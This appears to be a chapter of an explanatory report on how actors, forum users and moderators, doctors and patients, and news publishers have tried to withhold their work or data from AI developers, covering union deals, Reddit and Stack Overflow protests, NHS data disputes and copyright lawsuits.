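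Equity and Pact reached a deal in November 2026 without a statutory ballot. Contracts will make clear that a producer has permission to use an actor's replica for a specific project, rather than "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026). The deal also raises minimum fees on films with budgets above £50 million by 24.1 per cent over three years, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Equity recommended the deal to the nearly 8,000 members eligible to vote in a ballot due to close on 30 November.

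The threat to refuse scans probably helped, but how much is unclear. Pact's notice of the ballot, *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI* (Rumney, 2025), called the talks "constructive". Project-by-project consent had also been standard in Hollywood for two years, so British producers who work with American studios were already used to it. Equity may have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

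In early 2026 many German dubbing actors refused to work for Netflix under a new contract that let the company use their recordings to train AI. Netflix told them that they had misunderstood the clause, and warned that it might have to release some titles in Germany with subtitles only. The refusal could hurt Netflix because German audiences expect dubbing and often know a foreign star by one particular German voice, so they notice a replacement. But the actors lost fees for every title they refused, and they couldn't withdraw their earlier recordings. A voice actor with decades of archived work has already supplied plenty of material for a voice model, if the contracts and the law allow its use.

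For video game performers, withholding labour and withholding data are nearly the same. They record lines and movements in a studio, and the company stores the recordings as files that it can edit, recombine or use to make new performances. The US actors' union went on strike against major game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI. One difficult issue was whether AI protections would cover people who supply a character's movements but not its face or voice. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and members ratified a new contract in July.

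Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* identifies the treatment of AI as the contract's most notable change. The contract requires companies to get consent for digital replicas and disclose how they use them, and it lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. The game companies accepted this limit on using replicas during strikes almost a year before the film studios did. The strike restricted what the companies could make from recordings they already owned, but it didn't give performers control over the recordings themselves.

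### What strikes won and what control of data won

Strikes have been most effective where the studios needed people to turn up for work. The 2023 strikes won rules on writers' credits and pay, a requirement for actors' consent to digital replicas, and larger pay rises than in 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that actors' minimum pay rose 7 per cent in the first year of the 2023 contract, compared with 3 per cent in 2026. The video game performers' long strike won protections similar to those in film.

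Strikes have done little to give writers and actors a say over AI training. Two of the longest strikes in Hollywood's history produced no limit on it, and the unions won the notice clause three years later without striking. This is probably mainly because the studios own the material and see licensing it as their own decision. Timing may also have mattered, since in 2023 neither side knew how courts would treat training or what a studio's library was worth. If a court decides that developers need a licence, the studios will have more to sell, and the unions will have more reason to demand a share.

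Workers have gained more from controlling data when the data is their own face, voice or body. Actors can refuse a scan, and the law in some US states protects people against commercial use of their likeness, so producers have some reason to agree terms with them. Writers have no equivalent, because a script doesn't carry its writer's likeness and the studio can use it without the writer. This may explain why RedShark News found the writers' 2026 protections "notably weaker" than the actors'.

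Actors' control over their data may not last without a contract. Equity's threat worked only to the extent that producers needed to scan actors, and the American actors had to negotiate protection against replicas made without a scan. As the software improves, a few hours of ordinary footage may be enough, and the producer will have that anyway. An actor who refuses a scan will then be withholding very little, and will depend on the union's rules for using the footage.

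## Forum data: platforms that sell what their users wrote

Forum users generally own what they write, but they license it to the platform, so they can't stop the platform from selling it, just as screenwriters can't stop a studio from selling scripts it owns. Reddit, a discussion site, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, have both sold AI developers access to users' posts. Neither shares the fees with its users.

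### How a licence became something to sell

Under Reddit's user agreement, people keep ownership of their posts but give the company a licence that is "perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". Because the licence is irrevocable, users can't cancel it by closing their accounts. Because it is sublicensable, Reddit can grant the same rights to Google without asking them. It is also non-exclusive, so users can sell their own posts to a developer, though hardly any would find a buyer.

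For years Reddit had little reason to treat this licence as a product, because developers could get the posts for free through its application programming interface (API), a channel that lets outside software fetch posts in bulk. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of the API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told The New York Times that the company didn't need to give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free.

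Crawlers could still copy Reddit's web pages, so in mid-2024 the company changed its robots.txt file to disallow all of them. Willison (2024) noted that Google was by then the only search engine that worked on Reddit, and thought the likely reason was Google's AI licence with Reddit.

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the February 2024 licence gave Google real-time access to Reddit's forums for $60 million a year, and a similar deal with OpenAI a few months later was worth an estimated $70 million a year. The Information reported that, before the OpenAI deal, Reddit expected data licences to bring in more than $66 million in 2024, or about 6 per cent of its revenue. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that all of Reddit's revenue outside advertising, including the licences, came to $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with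 $847 million from advertising.

### The Reddit blackout

Reddit's new charges hurt small software companies before they brought in any money from AI developers. The price was 24 cents per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, so it would have owed roughly $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. Many moderators, the unpaid volunteers who run Reddit's communities, relied on apps like Apollo.

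On 12 June 2023 Reddit moderators closed more than 8,000 communities to outsiders. Most planned to reopen after two days, but some stayed closed longer. The moderators were protesting about apps and prices, not AI training, but they still withheld years of posts at once, including from people who arrived through Google. CNBC reported that Google executives admitted to staff that users were "not quite happy" with search during the blackout. A collective refusal can therefore quickly damage a service that depends on fetching current pages, though this one did not affect the copies that developers had already made for training.

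After moderators announced the blackout, and a few days before it began, Reddit exempted moderation tools and non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. The blackout itself didn't change Reddit's prices, and Apollo shut down at the end of June. Reddit also warned moderators who kept their communities closed that it could replace them. In 2024 it began to require moderators to get staff approval before making a public community private, so another blackout of the same kind would need Reddit's permission.

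### The Stack Overflow strike and the deleted answers

Stack Overflow's moderators are also volunteers, and in June 2023 many of them went on strike. The company had told them that, in most cases, they could no longer remove answers just because they suspected AI had written them. The strikers thought this would fill the site with confident, wrong answers. They were also angry that the company had stopped publishing its regular "data dump", a free download of all the site's public posts, while it considered how to deal with AI developers.

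For about two months, strikers stopped handling reports of bad posts. The company then agreed to let moderators remove suspected AI answers based on agreed signs, and to keep providing the data dump. This is the clearest victory forum volunteers have won, and they won it by withholding labour. They also wanted the site's data to stay open, whereas a striker who wanted to keep posts away from AI developers would have had reason to welcome the end of the dump.

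The protest in 2024 came much closer to a data strike. In May, Stack Overflow announced that OpenAI would get access to its posts through a paid interface and that ChatGPT would credit the site. Neither company published the price. Some users then tried to delete their answers, but the site doesn't let authors delete an answer that the asker has accepted. One game developer instead replaced the text of his most popular answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended him for a week.

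Even without the suspensions, the deletions would probably have made little difference. Stack Overflow held nearly 60 million questions and answers. If 1,000 people had each deleted 50 answers, they would have removed less than 0.1 per cent of that total, and AI developers could have found the deleted answers in older copies.

### Why contributors can't take old answers back

Stack Overflow's users publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially, as long as they credit the author and share any adapted version on the same terms. Nobody can revoke the licence for people who already have a copy, so they can keep using an answer under those terms after its author deletes it.

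This is why the answers appear in so many training sets. Kandpal and colleagues could include posts from Stack Overflow's network in the Common Pile, their collection of openly licensed text, without asking the company or the people who wrote the posts.

The licence requires credit, which chatbots rarely give to the author of a programming answer, so its conditions might give contributors some say. But if a court decides that training is fair use, a developer doesn't need the licence and doesn't have to meet its conditions. Even if the conditions apply, they entitle an author to credit, not to payment or a veto.

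The open licence on its posts also prevents Stack Overflow from selling exclusive use of old ones, though it can sell fast, convenient access to new ones, much as Wikimedia does. In July 2024 the company moved its data dump to its own website and asked people who downloaded it to agree not to use it for training large language models. Some users objected that this went against the licence, and volunteers put copies back on the Internet Archive, where anyone could download them without agreeing to anything.

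### People who simply stopped posting

A few users were deleting answers, but many more had stopped writing them. New questions on Stack Overflow fell from more than 100,000 a month shortly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to a few thousand a month by the end of 2025.

ChatGPT was not the only cause of Stack Overflow's decline. Activity had been falling for years, and many newcomers found the site unfriendly. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other forums. The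 quality of posts, judged by users' votes, did not change noticeably, so the drop was not limited to trivial questions.

Reddit's programming communities did better than Stack Overflow. *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no evidence that activity in the Reddit communities had declined, and suggested that social ties protected them. A chatbot can often supply the correct answer that people go to Stack Overflow for, but people also go to Reddit to talk to one another.

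The people who left Stack Overflow have almost certainly deprived AI developers of more data than all organised protests combined. Questions fell from 100,000 a month to 5,000, a loss of more than a million a year, along with their answers. The missing posts would also have included new material that older data can't cover, such as faults in a programming library released last month. The 2024 deletions affected old answers that AI developers already had.

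However, the users who left gained no leverage by leaving. Most left because the developer's product was more convenient. They weren't holding out for terms, and a developer had nobody to negotiate with.

The loss also hurt AI developers less than one might expect from these numbers. Programmers now often ask a chatbot what they would once have asked in public, and the chatbot's developer may be able to learn from the conversation, depending on the user's settings. Developers can also train on software documentation and on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Their models have become much better at programming since 2023, while posting on Stack Overflow fell sharply. The developers hurt most are probably those with few users of their own, who relied on public answers and can't see the private chats that replaced them.

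### Reddit as the party that refuses

Reddit has much more power than its users to withhold posts from AI developers, and has been testing that power in court. It has only a non-exclusive licence to the posts, and under US law the holder of such a licence generally can't sue for copyright infringement. Reddit has therefore had to find other legal grounds for protecting them.

Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 under California law, with claims including breach of its user agreement and interference with its servers. Anthropic argued that this was a copyright dispute and moved it to a federal court. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). She found that the claims concerned how Anthropic had gained access, the strain on Reddit's servers and Reddit's privacy commitments to its users. The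 order decides only which court will hear the case, and its statements about Anthropic's conduct rest on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer. The ruling could still matter a great deal, because fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach of contract.

Reddit's case against Anthropic is partly about the privacy of Reddit's users, but the users aren't parties to it. If Reddit wins damages, it doesn't have to share them with its users.

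In a second lawsuit, filed in October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, and several companies that collect web data for others. Reddit accuses one of them, SerpApi, of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results and selling them to Perplexity. At the end of July 2026, a judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss most of the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. It is hard for a host to withhold data that it also wants people to find. Reddit can block every crawler but Google's and still have its posts copied from Google's results. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), objects that Reddit is threatening much more than AI scraping.

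Reddit's bargaining position is strongest in retrieval. Between August 2024 and June 2025, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, both cited Reddit more than any other site. Reddit was the second most cited site in ChatGPT. The Columbia Journalism Review reported these figures from the analytics company Profound.

But Reddit needs Google too. Google's summaries draw on Reddit's posts and give readers less reason to visit the site. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI as their 2024 deal neared its end, and Reddit's shares fell by about 9 per cent (The Next Web, *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*). They fell another 21 per cent on 31 July, after the company reported its results without announcing any new licences. Besides fees, Reddit wants chatbots to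 name it as the source of an answer and send people to its site, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

In October Reddit announced that it would move towards requiring visitors to log in, partly to stop scraping. Huffman said that most unauthorised access came through pages that people could read without an account. Reddit can afford this better than most websites, since its app and logged-in users bring in over 80 per cent of what it earns from its audience. Even so, it warned that its daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the last quarter of 2026 if traffic from search kept shrinking. Its shares fell 29 per cent the next day. Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%* (2026) quotes one firm of analysts, which thought the trouble with search showed "the problem with selling content to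 Google".

Scrapers may also be able to get around the plan by following links from search engines, since people who arrive that way will still see the linked page. If Reddit closed this gap, it would lose more visitors and shut out more researchers, who have already lost much of their access.

### What users won

Reddit exempted some apps after moderators announced the blackout, but it conceded nothing on prices once the blackout began. The moderators' strike at Stack Overflow won a policy on AI answers and a promise to keep the data open. Stack Overflow suspended the users who deleted their answers. No protest on either site won users a share of the licence fees or a right to refuse a sale.

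The two large protests don't show that forum users have no leverage, because they didn't ask for either of these things. They suggest that any leverage lies with the moderators. Reddit gave way a little when moderators threatened to close their communities, and Stack Overflow did so when its moderators stopped doing work it needed every day. Neither company gave way on its right to sell the posts it already held.

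Money may also be a poor reason for most users to organise. If the reported $130 million a year from Google and OpenAI went to Reddit's 130 million daily users, each would get a dollar a year. Moderators would gain more. About 60,000 were active each day around the time Reddit went public in 2024, and the same sum would give each of them over $2,000 a year. They are also far easier to organise than ordinary users, which fits Vincent's argument that small groups with scarce skills have the best chance. Reddit can replace individual moderators, but it would struggle to replace most of them at once with unpaid volunteers.

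The open licence that stops Stack Overflow's contributors from taking back their answers also lets them copy the whole archive, with credit, to a new forum with rules they prefer. They would still have to persuade people to ask questions there, and a new forum under the same licence couldn't keep AI developers out either. Reddit's users can't move its archive, because each person owns only their own posts in a conversation.

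## Medical data: patients, doctors and hospitals as gatekeepers

Several parties can keep a medical record from an AI developer: the patient, the doctor's practice, the hospital, the company that supplies the record software, and the state. Reddit, by contrast, decides alone who may buy its users' posts. Most patient records have never been on the web, so crawlers can't copy them, and training experiments found the clearest losses in medicine. Doctors and hospitals should therefore have more leverage than a newspaper. So far, doctors in England have used it mainly against their own government, often over matters that have little to do with AI.

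### Who can refuse

Most of the disputes concern secondary use, meaning any use of a patient's record other than caring for that patient, such as research, planning health services or training an AI model. The rules differ a lot from place to place.

| Who | England | EU, under the European Health Data Space | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Can opt out of research and planning uses, with exceptions | Can opt out of secondary use without giving a reason | Can refuse the sale of identifiable records, but not of de-identified ones |
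| Practice or hospital | Can refuse voluntary agreements, but not a legal order | Must supply data, unless it is very small | Can refuse to sell de-identified records, but must not obstruct lawful exchange of identifiable ones |
| Software supplier | Acts on the instructions of the practice or hospital | Must supply data for which it is legally responsible | Risks fines if it obstructs exchange |
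| State | Can order practices to supply data | Decides, through a public body, who gets access | Sets the rules, but holds few of the records itself |

In England, each general practice is the "data controller" for its patients' records, so it is legally responsible for how others use them. The GP partners who run the practice decide what to share (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Hospitals control their own records in the same way, and individual hospital doctors usually have no say. Patients can register a "Type 1" opt-out with their practice, which stops their identifiable GP record from leaving the practice for secondary uses. They can also use the National Data Opt-Out, which covers records from across the health service but not anonymised data or data that the law requires a practice to supply.

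These rules confuse even GP practices. When the campaign group Just Treatment got patients to write to their GPs in 2026, one practice replied that patients could not opt out of a particular NHS data system, while another offered a Type 1 opt-out for the same purpose (Just Treatment, *NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform*, 2026).

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, though most of its rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029. Under these rules, a public body, rather than the hospital, decides whether a company or university can use patient records. It can grant access for listed purposes, including training and testing AI systems for health care. The hospital must then supply the data and can charge for the cost of doing so, but it can't withhold the data to get a higher price. Doctors who practise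 alone and practices with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover are exempt, unless their country decides otherwise. Patients can opt out at any time, although national law may let public bodies override them for important purposes such as public health.

US patients have less say. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires a hospital to get a patient's permission before selling identifiable records, but it doesn't cover de-identified ones. A hospital can de-identify a record by removing 18 kinds of detail, such as names and exact dates, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. In 2019 a patient sued Google and the University of Chicago's medical centre over records the hospital had given the company to develop prediction software. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that he couldn't sue because he had not shown that the transfer harmed him.

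Research ethics boards can also waive consent. *TEDDY* (2026) describes a model that predicts children's illnesses from their past diagnoses at a Texas hospital. The board waived both consent and HIPAA authorisation because the risk was minimal and asking every family was impracticable. The hospital's rules barred public release of the records and the trained model. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for intensive-care patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. In both cases only the hospital, not the patients, could refuse. But the *TWICE* researchers also used two intensive-care databases that are open to approved researchers, so a developer that one hospital turns away may find a substitute.

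US law also limits refusals to share medical data. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 penalises "information blocking", or obstructing the lawful exchange of electronic health records. Software suppliers risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, and hospitals can lose some of their payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. These rules cover identifiable records, so a hospital may still decline to sell de-identified ones to a developer. But if a patient asks for their own record to go to an app such as ChatGPT, a hospital that obstructs the transfer may be breaking the law. A hospital can therefore bargain over bulk data for training, but has much less power over the retrieval of individual records at a patient's request.

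### The 2021 plan to collect GP records

In 2021 NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency in England, prepared to collect GP records from the whole country for research and planning. It issued a "data provision notice", which legally obliges practices to supply the data. Patients had only a few weeks to opt out before the first collection, and many had never heard of the plan.

Some practices refused to comply. GPs in Tower Hamlets, in east London, organised an open letter objecting that patients had not given informed consent. They wanted NHS Digital to write to every patient and the law to guarantee a right to opt out. According to The BMJ's *GP data scheme may face further delay*, the signatories included three local medical committees representing 113 practices. That was under 2 per cent of the practices in England, and some of the 113 may not have been ready to refuse.

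Patients acted in much larger numbers, with more than a million registering a national opt-out in a single month that summer. This brought the total to about one patient in 20. NHS Digital, which had already postponed the collection once after a legal challenge, then quietly withdrew the notice. Ministers promised that collection would not start until patients could have their data deleted and researchers could work in a secure environment.

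The protest was about privacy and control, and neither doctors nor patients asked for money. It was the most successful refusal in English medicine, probably because doctors, patients and lawyers all pressed at once. It also shaped later policy. *BMA planning GP collective action around patient data sharing*, in the GP magazine Pulse, reports that in early 2026 the government told NHS England, which has absorbed NHS Digital, to start extracting identifiable GP data for research, but on an opt-in basis.

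### Data as one item in a pay dispute

In 2024 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, began to use data in a dispute about funding. That August, 98.3 per cent of the more than 8,500 GPs who voted backed collective action, according to Reuters. Practices could choose from a list of actions, including leaving data-sharing agreements. They could also switch off a function that let other providers, such as pharmacies, write to the GP record. *BMA FAQs on GP Connect 'Update Record'* (Wrigley and Coley, 2024) described switching it off as collective action that did not breach the GPs' contract.

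The BMA agreed a new contract in early 2025 that came with £889 million of extra funding. Withholding data was one of about ten actions practices could take. Another was capping the number of patients they saw each day, which probably worried ministers more. Nobody can say how much of the money, if any, came from withholding data.

The BMA has been in dispute with the government again since October 2025, and ministers imposed a new contract in April 2026 after almost 17,000 GPs had rejected it. This time the union started with data. Katie Bramall, who then chaired its GP committee, had told members that GP records were "worth billions" and that withholding them would disrupt the government's plans. She also saw no reason why the government couldn't make money from the records, given proper safeguards.

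She said that withholding data would reduce GPs' legal risk, increase patients' trust and "strike at the heart of Government agendas". Tonkin (2026), in *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*, reports that the union wanted to show how much the health service relies on data from general practice. But the dispute was about workload and funding. By September the main demand was an extra £50 per patient, according to Pye (2026), in *Extra £50 per patient would ‘regain’ ground lost to inflation*. With more than 60 million registered patients, that would cost over £3 billion a year.

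The action was fairly mild. Tonkin describes practices refusing to honour existing voluntary agreements for secondary use, whereas in *GP collective action* the BMA asks them only to sign no new agreements and to review those they have. Practices still share data for a patient's own care. People planning local services lose data, as do researchers at universities, charities and companies.

Pulse's editor, Sofia Lind, recounts in *The GP collective action that maybe isn’t* that the health department called the GPs' action a "data audit" that would have no impact. Lind also understood that the GP committee's leaders had advised against action because the government had threatened to exclude them from talks on a new contract from 2028. The department had a reason to play down the effect, but the union's next steps suggest that action over data alone wasn't enough. In June the union asked practices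 to turn off software that prompts them to prescribe cheaper medicines, and in July it asked them to refuse some work that hospitals pass to them.

The BMA postponed further escalation in September when talks resumed. On 4 December it said the talks had made too little progress and called for more action by 7 January 2027 (BMA's *Campaigning on the future of General Practice* (2026)). After seven months, withholding data had not won the extra £50.

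### The Foresight pause

GPs' objections stopped an AI project in 2025. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were training a model called Foresight on de-identified records from 57 million people in England to predict events such as heart attacks and hospital admissions. In May, a joint IT committee of the BMA and the Royal College of GPs learned that the data included GP records collected for Covid-19 research.

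The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project, Pulse reported. The BMA's David Wrigley said GPs had not known about this use of the data. RCGP (2025) also stressed GPs' duty as data controllers to make sure nobody used the data beyond its agreed purpose.

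medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, complained to the regulator as well. It argued that the researchers had relied on an emergency permission from 2020 for a project that only began in 2023 (medConfidential (2025)). NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused in July 2026.

The GPs wanted control over what the records were used for and did not ask for payment. They could not withhold the records, because NHS England already held them. They could still stop the project because the records and the model had never left NHS England's secure computing environment, where both remained "under strict NHS control" (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025). NHS England could therefore switch off access. A newspaper cannot do this to a developer that has its own copy of the archive.

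It is hard to know what patients lost from the pause. Foresight might have led to earlier treatment, but medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) points out that the researchers' 2026 paper contains no results, because they had not asked for any to be checked for release before the pause. The group therefore questions the claims of success in the original publicity. The pause also affected publicly funded researchers, but not OpenAI or Google, which had no access to these records.

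### Palantir and the NHS data platform

The largest dispute in 2026 was over Palantir running the NHS's Federated Data Platform, software that links records across hospitals and other NHS bodies for planning and care. Palantir is a US company known for its work with intelligence and security agencies. Its contract to supply the platform, awarded in 2023, is worth up to £330 million over seven years. Palantir may process the records only on the NHS's instructions, so the dispute is mostly about trust in a supplier and has little to do with AI training.

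Critics object to Palantir's politics and clients, and to the risk that the NHS will come to depend on the company. In 2025 the BMA's annual meeting resolved to oppose Palantir's software and to produce guidance on doctors' rights to refuse to use it (BMA, *ARM 2025*). In early 2026 the union told doctors to look into refusing any use of Palantir's NHS platform beyond direct care, citing the company's work for US immigration enforcement, according to Digital Health's *BMA calls for NHS doctors to reject using the FDP*.

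In July the BMA asked all integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services, which GP records went into the platform and whether Palantir's engineers could see identifiable data. If the BMA found misuse, it would help GPs remind patients that they could opt out (Pulse's *BMA to urge GPs to promote data opt-outs*). This threat drew on the events of 2021, when patients' opt-outs had more effect than practices' refusals. The National Data Guardian, an official adviser on health data, had said in June that more Palantir staff had access than she had assumed.

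Thousands of patients also wrote to their GPs asking them to keep their data out of the platform. Some practices said they would not share data until the law forced them to. Others found they had nothing to withhold because their care board wasn't sending GP records to Palantir.

In November the government decided to keep Palantir until 2029 and start looking for a new supplier in late 2027. Health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", but did not say whether Palantir could bid again (Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The government was committed only until March 2027 and could have extended the contract to 2031, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. Opponents therefore did not end the contract at the first opportunity, but the government gave up the option of the last two years. The Doctors' Association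 UK (DAUK), a campaigning group, called the decision a missed opportunity (*Palantir*, 2026). Two parliamentary committees had also called for the contract to end, and they probably had more influence than the practices that refused to share data.

### How the state can remove the right to refuse

When Pulse reported the BMA's plans in March 2026, one GP asked in the comments whether the government would just change the rules on who controls the data. In May the government brought forward a bill that would let it do so. The bill, which ministers call the NHS Modernisation Bill and others call the Health Bill, would allow a "single patient record" combining GP, hospital and eventually social care records for everyone in England.

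The details would come later, in regulations. *The Single Patient Record*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, explains that these could force organisations to share data, fine those that don't and set aside the usual duty of confidentiality. *Health Bill*, by another law firm, Burges Salmon, notes that the power could extend to IT suppliers. Two companies, EMIS and TPP, supply the record systems of nearly all English practices, so if the state can get the records from them, a practice's refusal will have no effect.

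NHS England has also said it would not be appropriate for GPs to control the data in the new single patient record, Pulse reports. A critic in Digital Health's *GPs and hospitals to share patient data for single patient record* claims that the bill would abolish the Type 1 opt-out and seems likely to override the national one. The regulations could still preserve some form of opt-out. The bill reached committee stage in the House of Lords in the autumn. On 1 December, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) still argued that the bill should guarantee patients' rights.

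The government had wanted a joined-up record for years, so the GPs' action did not cause the bill, but each refusal gives ministers another reason to want these powers. Doctors who use their control of records as leverage risk losing it, which has not happened to screenwriters or publishers.

### What uneven refusal does to the data

Even a low opt-out rate can damage research, because some groups opt out more than others. Suppose a dataset covers 90,000 patients from a majority group and 10,000 from a minority group that has more reason to distrust the authorities, and 5 per cent of the majority opt out compared with 40 per cent of the minority.

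| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Records before opt-outs | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Records after opt-outs | 85,500 | 6,000 |
| Rise in standard error | About 3 per cent | About 29 per cent |
| Standard error for a condition that 10 per cent of the group have | From 0.100 to 0.103 points | From 0.300 to 0.387 points |

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth through chance alone. It is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so keeping 95 per cent of the records multiplies it by 1/√0.95, or about 1.03, and keeping 60 per cent multiplies it by 1/√0.6, or about 1.29. The whole dataset has lost only 8.5 per cent of its records, so a researcher who looks at the total may not notice the problem.

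This assumes that the people who opt out are otherwise like those who stay. If they aren't, the error can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 of the minority group's 10,000 members have a stigmatised condition, and 600 of them opt out, along with 3,400 of the others. The group still has 6,000 records, but only 400 show the condition, so its rate appears to be 6.7 per cent instead of 10. That error of 3.3 points is more than eight times the standard error, and collecting more records in the same way would not correct it. Researchers can give the remaining records more weight so that the group counts for its proper share, but this doesn't recover the missing patients' records.

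A practice's refusal to share records can also leave some groups underrepresented in research. About a third of the people in Tower Hamlets are Bangladeshi, a much higher proportion than in England as a whole. If its practices had withheld their records in 2021 while most others complied, national research would have lost a disproportionate number of Bangladeshi patients, including many who were happy to share.

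### The duty to share and the case for refusing

The main argument for a duty to share medical records is that patients who take a medicine today benefit from the records of earlier patients, and those who opt out still benefit from everyone else's. The RECOVERY trial, which showed in 2020 that a cheap steroid saved the lives of some Covid-19 patients, relied on NHS records to follow what happened to its participants.

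The government justifies the single patient record largely by its benefits to patients' own care. It expects the record to prevent up to 20,000 emergency department visits and 6,000 hospital admissions a year (UK government's *20,000 fewer A&E visits a year thanks to single patient record*). These are good reasons for a hospital to see a GP's notes, but they have little bearing on secondary uses such as research. GPs who refused to share data for research in 2026 kept sharing it for direct care.

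The case for refusing rests on trust. medConfidential argues in *The Adolescent Health Study* that offering people a choice and then using their data anyway "poisons trust" in every later project. Patients who don't trust the system can also withhold information from their doctors, which no law can prevent. Someone who fears that a record will reach an employer or the immigration authorities may not mention a drug problem, which harms both the research and their own treatment. Compulsory sharing could therefore make medical records less complete.

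When some groups opt out more than others, the case for including people's records and the case for letting them refuse both become stronger. The minority group in the example would gain most from better data about its own health, but its members opt out because they have less trust, and overriding them would probably reduce that trust further. Clear limits on who can see the records, and an opt-out they can rely on, seem more likely to persuade them to take part.

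Doctors who withhold data to protect confidentiality are doing what most patients would expect. It is harder to justify withholding research data to win more funding, as the BMA has partly done. Patients bear the consequences without having been asked, and those who want to contribute to cancer research can't easily overrule their practice. The union can reply that better-funded practices are good for patients too, and that GPs should have been reviewing these agreements anyway. That is a fair reply, but it would be more convincing if practices promised to keep up their new standards after receiving the money.

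Under the EU's rules, hospitals will have to supply data while patients keep the right to opt out, so hospitals will lose most of their power to demand better terms from AI developers. But many doctors' practices are small enough to be exempt, and unless national law includes them, they could still withhold records in a dispute over pay. A single patient who opts out has no bargaining power, though a million opting out together, as happened in England in 2021, might have some.

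## Whether the law backs a refusal: the news publishers' lawsuits

A hospital can keep its records on its own computers, but a newspaper has to publish its articles to earn money from them. Once the articles are online, the newspaper's power to refuse an AI developer depends largely on copyright law. A developer that copies an article needs permission unless an exception applies, and in the United States the main exception is fair use. If training counts as fair use, a publisher can still put up technical barriers, but it can't use copyright against a developer that gets a copy anyway.

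US judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of the work the copier took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Purpose and market effect usually matter most, and judges tend to favour copying that is "transformative", meaning it adds something new instead of replacing the original. Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to show that it applies.

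### Ross, Bartz and Kadrey

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training sided with a company that had refused to license its work. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search tool with AI. Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence and that Ross copied the headnotes anyway, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each paired a legal question, often taken from a headnote, with four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from great to irrelevant.

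In February 2025 federal judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and could not rely on fair use. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

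The ruling may not extend to chatbots. Ross's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions, and the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Right holders are more hopeful that it will apply. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) makes their case for the Copyright Alliance, a trade group, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. OpenAI and Microsoft can afford to wait for an answer, but Ross shut its service in 2021, long before the appeal, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026).

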